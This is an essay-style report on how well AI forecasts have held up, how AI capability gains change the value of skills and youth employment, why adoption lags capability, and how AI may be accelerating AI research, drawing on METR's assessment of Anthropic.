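The first four rows come from a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, with SWE-bench figures as reported by Lifland and Kokotajlo. The fifth row is the median expert's answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that answer soon after the survey closed. The last row is from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares that survey's forecasts with what happened. The Millennium problems are mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them.

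Forecasts for a year ahead were fairly accurate, with errors in both directions. The two long-range forecasts predicted dates that were 5 and 28 years too late. Because 2030 is four years away, the accuracy of the year-ahead forecasts is little reason to trust a forecast for that year.

One reason is that AI models can go from failing a benchmark to solving it within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, still a large rise in eight months. Because the setup affects the score, forecasters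 have to predict the software around a model as well as the model itself.

The most careful recent panel still expects human-level AI late. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is demanding:

- It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
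- It must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 moves the year by which experts see an even chance from 2050 to the late 2050s.

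The panel's near-term answers are a reason to doubt those dates. The median expert gave even odds that AI would succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2030. While the survey was still open, METR found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had that success rate on tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, which would take less than six months at a four-month doubling time and less than ten at a seven-month one. Each doubling would have to take about three years for AI to reach eight hours only in mid-2030. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which the model nearly reached more than seven months early.

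### What the British government changed in its scenarios

Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored, but revisions to them show which assumptions aged badly. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) dates from the winter of 2023–24. In its slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", capabilities were only somewhat better than in the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. In its June 2026 set, the office replaced that scenario with "Slow Burn", where AI is more capable, writing nearly all code and completing software tasks that take an experienced person days.

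The office rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on several scales. It came to expect more from the technology, and it cut the capability rating of the scenario once called "AI Wild West" from 3 to 1 because that scenario now represents a slowdown. It also lowered the slow scenario's adoption rating from 2 to 1, the least use of AI that it finds plausible by 2030. It raised the adoption rating from 3 to 5 for the scenario in which AI displaces many workers, reasoning that displacement on that scale requires a great many firms to adopt AI.

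### Forecasts about jobs and skills

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This is the most famous estimate of AI's effect on jobs. Working with other researchers, they judged by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702.

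Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of what machines would be able to do by 2033, but newspapers often presented it as a forecast of job losses. Read that way, it has done badly, since US employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2024 than in 2013. The ranking of occupations may be more useful to check. Accountants got a 94% probability of automation and developers of application software 4%, because the method treated creative work, social skill and dexterity as the main obstacles for machines. Social skill and dexterity have held up well as obstacles, but the low probability for software developers now looks wrong, because software development is the field in which AI agents have since advanced fastest.

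In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this forecast as missed. Hinton has since told *The New York Times* that he was speaking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would have qualified as a radiologist around 2025, so his remark should be judged as career advice by the demand for radiologists from then on. Demand was strong in 2025, and US training programmes offered a record number of places. Nobody knows yet whether demand will stay strong for a whole career.

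The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* reports give employers' estimates of how much of their workers' core skills will change, usually over about five years. The estimates were 35% in 2016, 42% in 2018, 57% in 2020, 44% in 2023 and 39% in 2025. The figure peaked during the pandemic and has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't track progress in AI. The Forum has not measured afterwards how much skills did change, so the estimates can't be scored, but they are hard to believe together. If 35% of skills changed by 2020 and 57% of the rest by 2025, a typical worker would have kept only 28% of their 2015 core skills by 2025. Teachers, nurses and accountants would hardly say their work had changed that much. Employers probably count a skill as changed when the tools change, even if workers don't have to learn a new skill.

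### Too slow on capability, too fast on jobs?

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will replace workers. Panels of forecasters have generally underestimated AI's abilities. Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, experts did somewhat better, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Events that the company heads expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were above average but often still too low. One predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

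There are many exceptions. AI scored lower on SWE-bench than both the scenario and the survey had predicted. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood Research judged that prediction wrong in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Of the five settled predictions on the AI Forecast Ledger, only one came true, and it was about the Mathematical Olympiad. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasters in general. Todd's period has the opposite bias, because AI progressed unusually fast during it.

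The second half of the claim fits the famous predictions about jobs but not the panels. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. But they underestimated how much AI would be used. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Even the AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Businesses adopted AI faster than expected without cutting many jobs. The famous predictions were wrong because they assumed that a machine able to do a task would soon replace the person who does it.

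### Why informed people still differ by decades

Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for AI automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through.

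Definitions explain less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel whose median is 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a much earlier date even though it forecasts a more capable system. Its top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. The panel's conditions on price, sale and agreement among its members could add a few years to its date, but hardly twenty.

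Most of the remaining disagreement is about which past events to use as a guide. Some people look to the history of technology, in which very few inventions have transformed the economy within a decade, while others look to AI benchmarks, where progress has been steep and fairly steady for a decade. Trends don't always support the earlier date. In late 2025, an article from Redwood Research used them to argue against Anthropic's forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. METR's trend implied that AI would handle tasks of only about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and breakthroughs large enough to break such a trend had occurred about once a decade. The article put the chance of Anthropic being right at about 6%. AI reached the three-hour mark by May, which weakens the argument, but Anthropic's forecast is still unresolved,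 and the article proposes judging it in mid-2027.

Even if people agreed on the measurements, they would still disagree about whether AI that automates AI research would transform the economy quickly. METR (2025) therefore worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments.

People also see different evidence. The forecast of November 2026 rests largely on data from inside Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, on private conversations with researchers at AI companies. Insiders know things that others don't, but they may overrate their own tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast. A METR study of developers had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected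 AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the August formula gives a date of September 2027 for the automated coder if the present speedup is 4 times, and May 2029 if it is 1.2 times.

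## How a gain in AI capability changes the value of a skill

AI takes over individual tasks within the jobs that employers hire people to do. A radiologist reads images, but also decides which scan a patient needs, discusses unusual findings with surgeons and is responsible for the diagnosis. In his 2016 forecast about radiologists, Hinton considered only the reading of images.

AI substitutes for a skill when it does the work in a person's place, and complements a skill when it makes the person's part of the work more valuable. Both can happen in the same job. For example, an AI system that drafts translations substitutes for a translator's drafting, but may complement the translator's knowledge of what a contract term means in a Spanish court.

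The tasks within a job usually depend on each other, so a change in one alters the value of the others. Even a brilliant analysis, for example, is worth little if it rests on the wrong data. The effect is different when tasks are separate. If someone translates on Mondays and teaches the piano on Tuesdays, automating the translation leaves the value of the lessons unchanged.

### An example with five steps

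Economists often describe this dependence with a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains that it takes its name from the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One bad part ruined the whole, so the model multiplies the qualities of the steps instead of adding them:

$$Q = q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5$$

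Suppose a consultancy report has five steps: collecting data, analysing it, making charts, writing the text and deciding what to advise. Each step has its own chance $q$ of being free of serious error, and the whole report has a chance $Q$ of being sound. If people do every step with $q = 0.90$, $Q$ is $0.90^5$, or 0.59.

Now AI raises the first four steps from 0.90 to 0.99. The value of a small improvement in the fifth step is the product of the other four, so it rises by 46%, from $0.90^4 = 0.656$ to $0.99^4 = 0.961$. Better advice is worth more because the rest of the report is more reliable.

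Then AI learns to give the advice as well. The table follows a consultant who does the fifth step at 0.95.

| Stage | Sound reports with the consultant | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the other four steps at 0.90 | 62% | 0% | +62 points |
| AI does the other four at 0.99 | 91% | 0% | +91 points |
| AI can also advise, at 0.90 | 91% | 86% | +5 points |
| AI can also advise, at 0.99 | 91% | 95% | −4 points |

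The consultant's skill is the same in every row, but its value rises by almost half and then nearly disappears, because the alternative changes from no advice to adequate advice. Good advice matters just as much in the last row, but the client can get it without the consultant. Someone who advises at 0.995 would still add half a percentage point.

The 46% rise depends on the number of steps in the job. Each step that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the value of the one step that doesn't improve by 1.1, so the rise is 10% for a job with two steps and 136% for a job with ten. The rise is smaller where a later step can repair an earlier mistake, as an editor repairs a draft.

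The example also leaves out time. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, one worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, so automating some of them leaves more time for the rest and can make the worker harder to replace. Suppose the consultant used to spend an hour on each step, and that the error rate is inversely proportional to the time spent. If AI took over the other four steps, the consultant could spend all five hours on the advice. That would cut its error rate from 10% to 2%, and AI would need a success rate of 0.98, instead of 0.90, to match the consultant.

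Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. They add, in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), that exposure indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. These indices average how much of an occupation's work AI could do, in the tradition of Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. The argument is convincing for the second row of the table, but the effect it describes would not protect workers in the fourth.

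AI can also take over a step that a person still does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without a person in between. If a person is better only at the middle step of three, the effort of stopping the AI, briefing the person and handing the work back may outweigh the benefit of a better result. The model implies that smooth improvements in AI can produce uneven gains in productivity, which fits Epoch AI's sudden handover of its chart-making.

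### When a more valuable skill earns more pay

A step can become more valuable without raising the pay of the person who does it. If almost anyone can give the advice in the example, competition among advisers passes the gain to employers and clients. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job.

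When machines take the routine part, the work that remains is harder on average. Fewer people can do it, and those who can earn more. When machines take the expert part, the remaining work is easier, more people qualify, and pay comes under pressure even though each worker produces more. Slides for an economics course at MIT (2026) set out the two cases for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

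| | Expert tasks automated | Routine tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | up | up |
| Expertise the remaining work needs | down | up |
| Employment | up | flat or down |
| Wages | flat or down | up |

Pay and employment can therefore move in opposite directions, and counting the tasks that have been automated doesn't predict either one. Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of American data. Computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mainly their simpler tasks, and their numbers fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks, and ended up with lower pay but more jobs.

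The same task can be expert work in one occupation and routine in another. Drafting a standard contract is one of the harder things a paralegal does but one of the easier things a senior lawyer does, so AI that drafts contracts could lower the paralegal's pay and raise the lawyer's.

Older software mostly took over work that programmers could write down as rules, much of it routine. AI does not reliably master routine work before difficult work. Models that solve very hard mathematics problems still struggle to follow Epoch AI's house style. AI may therefore take over the interesting half of a professional's work and leave the dull half. A rough way to predict the effect on pay is to estimate how long a capable newcomer would need to learn the tasks that AI does not do well. If the whole job used to take five years to learn and the remaining tasks take six months, pay will probably fall,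 even if everyone is still busy.

### Checking, liability, demand and competition

AI that often fails can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, AI produces a draft at almost no cost, the draft is right with probability $p$, and checking it takes $c$ minutes. If the person redoes the task after every failure, the expected time is

$$c + 60\,(1-p)$$

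With a 50% success rate and a ten-minute check, the task takes 40 minutes on average, a third less than the 60 minutes it takes without AI. If the check takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 70, and the person would be faster working without the AI. At 90% success, even the 40-minute check saves time, with an average of 46 minutes. A time horizon measured at 50% success can therefore matter a great deal to a programmer with good automatic tests but hardly at all to a historian who would have to reread the archive.

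Quick checking also makes a skill more exposed to AI, because AI tends to improve fastest on tasks whose results can be checked quickly. The ability to judge a result keeps its value where checking is slow, provided people still acquire it. Juniors have traditionally learned to judge work by doing it.

In some professions, the law requires a qualified person to sign off the work. A doctor signs a prescription, an auditor signs the accounts, and a court or regulator can hold that person responsible. AI cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so even a perfect draft needs a person's signature until the law changes or a company agrees to bear the liability. The requirement protects the signing role more than the number of people employed in it. If an engineer used to spend ten hours preparing and reviewing a design, and reviewing an AI design takes two, one engineer can sign off five times as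 many designs in the same time.

Clients may also want a person for reasons other than quality. Therapy patients, pupils who need someone to notice that they have given up, and buyers of a company who want to meet the seller face to face are paying partly for human attention. These preferences are hard to forecast because nobody has yet had to choose between a good human tutor and a better AI tutor at a fiftieth of the price.

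Demand decides how many people an occupation needs once each of them produces more. Let output per worker rise by a factor $g$, let the price fall by the same factor, and let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises sales by about $\varepsilon$%. Employment then changes by a factor of

$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

If productivity doubles and the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, employment stays the same, and if it is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. People won't file twice as many tax returns if accountants become cheaper, but companies may well order far more software if it becomes cheaper to develop.

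Before the current generation of AI, higher demand often outweighed the labor that AI saved. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms increased both sales and employment after adopting AI. Employment grew with uses such as computer security and fell with uses such as administrative processes. But the growing firms may have taken customers from rivals, so the result does not show that whole occupations grew. The price cuts in the formula may also not happen. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the French central bank, reported that some 7,000 firms expected AI to bring higher productivity, slightly fewer jobs and no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years. If the firms are right, much of the gain will go to profits or wages and will do little to expand sales.

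Finally, a skill's value depends on how many other people turn to it. Suppose an occupation of a million loses a tenth of its jobs, and half of those who leave retrain for an occupation of 100,000. The number of people competing there rises by 50%, which puts pressure on pay even though AI has not touched the work. Autor and Thompson (2026) describe the same pressure in *Beyond Job Displacement*, when automation simplifies a job and newly qualified workers enter it. If a skill is quick to learn, widely recommending it as safe from AI can attract enough people to lower its value. Long training, licensing and work that many people dislike all slow this influx.

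### Why adoption lags behind capability

None of this happens until organisations use the AI. The best-known argument that this will take decades is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They treat inventing AI methods, building products on them and adopting those products as separate stages. During adoption, people change how they work and institutions change their rules. Better models speed up only the early stages.

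Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that errors have serious consequences in fields such as medicine, that much of the knowledge an organisation relies on can only come from experience inside it, and that benchmarks don't measure most of what professionals do. A lawyer, for example, does much more than answer bar exam questions. They point out that around 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would favour people who can specify a task well and notice when a result is wrong.

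The strongest counterargument from 2026 is that AI needs less rebuilding than electricity did. It reaches offices through computers they already own, and GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0 show that it can operate much of the software that staff use. AI can also read the manual, write the missing connection to an old database and train its own users, which removes some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Anthropic's higher-than-expected revenue supports this argument. AI companies also hardly need to wait for other organisations to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends on AI speeding up research inside a few laboratories, and caution elsewhere, such as in hospitals, cannot delay that.

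Surveys from 2026 show quick uptake and slow reorganisation. Genre and Parpais found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI early in the year, mainly in support functions. The share was 64% among the smallest of these firms and 83% among the largest. Only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. In Canada, 35.9% of workers had used generative AI for work in the year to March, according to Statistics Canada figures in Liang's *How AI is changing the workplace* (2026). The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. The two national figures don't show that France is ahead, because the Canadian one counts individual workers, while the French one counts a whole firm as a user if any part of it uses AI.

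Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underestimated how fast people start using AI, but so far they have been right that most organisations change slowly around it. Their comparison with electrification is less useful for predicting what happens once AI meets the standard for a whole step of the work, because the handover may then take weeks. For a person choosing a skill, the length of the delay is uncertain and varies by employer. If AI masters a task in 2027, people could still be paid to do it in hospitals in 2030, while software companies could stop paying people to do it within a year.

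### Young workers since 2022

If AI already substitutes for skills, the effect should appear first among people starting their careers, because they have little experience and employers can just not hire them. Researchers look for this effect by comparing occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three recent studies, from the United States, France and Canada, reach different conclusions.

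The American study has the most detailed data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. It divides occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper reports this as a gap of 19%, because 0.89 is 19% less than 1.10. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

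The 19% gap compares young people's employment in two groups of occupations and is not the share who lost their jobs. If each group employs 100 young people, and ten who would have joined one group join the other instead, the counts become 90 and 110 and the gap is 18%, with nobody out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 2%, so something like this accounts for much of the American gap. Young workers still did worse than older workers, whose employment grew in every age group. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them.

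The best evidence that AI has something to do with this comes from how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand over tasks from those in which they mostly work with the model. For the youngest group, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the handing over of tasks. The effect shrank with age. For workers in their forties, more collaborative use went with employment growth that was 2.4 points higher. They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind that schools and manuals teach, and complements the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice. We would also expect this pattern from the five-step example if juniors mainly do the steps that AI can do and seniors do the one it can't.

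Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that other causes are possible. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had been in relative decline since mid-2020, before ChatGPT existed. The decline continued well past the level of 2018–2019, so it was more than a return to normal. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18% to 9%, and in a second sample to a statistically insignificant 6%. This adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure if AI replaces what people learn at university. But leaving it out attributes too much of the decline to AI if graduates had a bad few years for unrelated reasons.

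*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combined French administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

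Departures fell almost as much as hiring, by 23% in the exposed occupations and 6% in the others. An employer that used to hire and lose 100 young people a year in exposed occupations would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its young staff would shrink by five a year. Part of the fall in hiring may have happened because fewer people left, which meant fewer vacancies to fill. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

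CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada economists found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or increased departures. They used monthly labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell by about a sixth in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, and by about a sixteenth in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people, from 3.2% to 3%. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell more, by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people then.

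### Why the three studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. The American headline figure is the number of people employed, the French one is permanent contracts signed, and the Canadian one is a hiring rate. Permanent hires can fall sharply while employment barely falls, as the French figures show.

The groups also differ, because the Canadian sample starts at age 15 and so includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, whose job prospects depend on consumer spending and on how many other young people are looking for work. Mehdi names American tariffs, the pandemic's aftermath and rapid changes in immigration as competing causes. Any of these could have hidden an effect of AI on more exposed jobs by reducing hiring in less exposed ones, but it is equally possible that AI had little effect.

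The ADP sample is large but tilted towards big firms and exposed occupations. National surveys represent the whole country but include few 23-year-old programmers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 percentage points by 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. A comparable calculation from the ADP data gives 13.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference themselves, and it is a strong reason not to apply the 19% figure to the whole American labour market.

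Results also depend on how a study defines exposure, so a lawyer could count as highly exposed in one study and protected in another. The French researchers had a language model rate tasks and took physical presence and human contact into account, while Statistics Canada separated exposed jobs that AI may complement from those it may replace.

Even within Canada, the result depends on the measure used. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while people leave or lose jobs at about the same rate in both. AI can't explain all of this difference, because the comparison begins before ChatGPT was released. But as in the American and French results, any harm falls on people trying to enter these occupations. All of these studies are consistent with AI having a modest effect on entry to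 some office jobs, mixed with a general slump in youth hiring.

### From these studies to 2030

The American gap rose from 15% to 19% in 11 months, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to project it forward. A straight line would reach nearly 40% by the end of 2030, but it would rest on two data points and assume that AI caused the whole gap.

The studies measure how employers responded to the AI they had. The data end between March and August 2026, before the leading models of late 2026, and the main American exposure ratings used GPT-4, a model from 2023. AI has since improved at work that those ratings treated as safe. As it reaches the less exposed occupations, they stop being a fair comparison, and the measured gap between them and the more exposed occupations could shrink because both groups are doing badly. Comparing occupations also misses anything that affects all of them, such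 as new demand created by cheaper services. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that the total effect on employment can't yet be judged, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still too modest.

The good results for experienced workers need the same caution. They match the second row of the consultant's table, where AI does the other steps and the step left to humans gains value. But we can't tell from payroll records up to June 2026 when AI will learn that last step. If AI takes a long time to learn it, the hiring slump will make experience scarcer, because people who weren't hired at 22 won't have eight years of practice at 30. If AI learns it soon, a student who copies the career of today's successful 45-year-old will be training for a step that no longer needs a person.

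## What could speed progress up: AI that does AI research

The more AI speeds up its own development, the sooner it may learn the steps of a job that still need a person. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. This helps them build better models sooner, and those models can do more of the next round of research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, though human researchers still direct it.

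Suppose a researcher suspects that a change in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. An AI agent writes the code for a test, starts a small training run, repairs it when it crashes and plots the results. The researcher decides whether to test the idea in a larger run. If the change works, the next model is more capable and can take over more of this work, perhaps including the choice of what to test. Whether each round is faster than the last depends on how much the better model helps and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

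### A model of the loop

Let $S$ be software quality, meaning how much capability developers get from a fixed amount of compute. When $S$ doubles, they need half as much compute for the same result. A simple model of its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\,\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,a-b}$$

where $k$ sets the present pace, $a$ is the return to research effort (how strongly better AI raises the output of research) and $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $a$ equals $b$, the two effects cancel and $S$ grows at a constant rate.

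Each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{a-b}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long. If $a-b$ is 0.15, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD paper's accelerating future. If $a-b$ is −0.38, each doubling takes 30% longer, as in the paper's slow future. The match is approximate because the paper projects time horizons, which may not double at the same rate as software quality.

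Small differences between $a$ and $b$ have a large effect over many doublings. If the first doubling takes eight months, ten doublings take 80 months when $a$ equals $b$, 52 months when $a$ is 0.15 higher than $b$, and 133 months when it is 0.15 lower. Nobody knows either number nearly that precisely. They may also change, since $a$ is small while people do most of the work and could rise sharply once AI can do all the research.

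The equation leaves out growth in compute and staff, which has kept AI progress going even as ideas got harder to find. If these outside inputs raise research effort at a rate $n$ and $a$ is below $b$, the growth rate of $S$ settles at

$$\frac{n}{b-a}$$

For example, with $b$ at 0.8 and no help from AI, the pace is $n/0.8$. If AI's help raises $a$ to 0.4, the pace doubles to $n/0.4$ and then stops rising. A company could therefore use AI to double its pace of progress without runaway acceleration.

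### Bottlenecks

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose it makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 days plus 20, so the whole is only 3.6 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

Even if the 80% took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be only fivefold. The unchanged part now takes up 20 of the 28 days, so halving it would save more time than making the rest a hundred times faster. In AI research, that part includes waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips and judging which results to believe.

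The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Researchers can often change the mix, for instance by writing more code to learn more from each experiment. In a July note, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used Anthropic's code output to estimate how much this matters. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and needed code in fixed proportion to their other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, including code. An eightfold rise doesn't fit that assumption of fixed proportions.

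Kwa instead used a standard economic formula in which more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another. If coding is half of the work, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. But research also needs compute, so Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55. This reduces the 2.8-fold productivity gain to an overall speed-up of 1.77.

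Kwa's estimate of researchers' productivity may be too high because AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same function, and researchers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In an earlier METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, with wide uncertainty. Correcting for this lowers the estimated productivity multiplier to about 2. Kwa's best guess was 2.5 from coding agents alone, and some colleagues at METR disagreed with the analysis.

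### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

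METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
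| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 quite possible |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained in one year what used to take almost two. The overall judgement uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covers only well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

The drop to 1.4 matters for any forecast about AI in general. METR gives two possible reasons for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its scores the better guide to real progress.

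The evidence for a faster trend also depends heavily on a few unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models could see an unchanged trend with a single step up, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The recent internal models are hard to reconcile with that reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope also steepens, to about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier one. The distinction matters because a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains, while a larger model gives a company one jump. The chart has too few models to show which description is right.

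Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the central question. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle that question.

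METR's arrangement with Anthropic also had limitations. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

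### How much of the acceleration AI causes

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because human developers had learned to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new training method, a wave of hiring or a larger model could just as well explain part of what METR measured at Anthropic.

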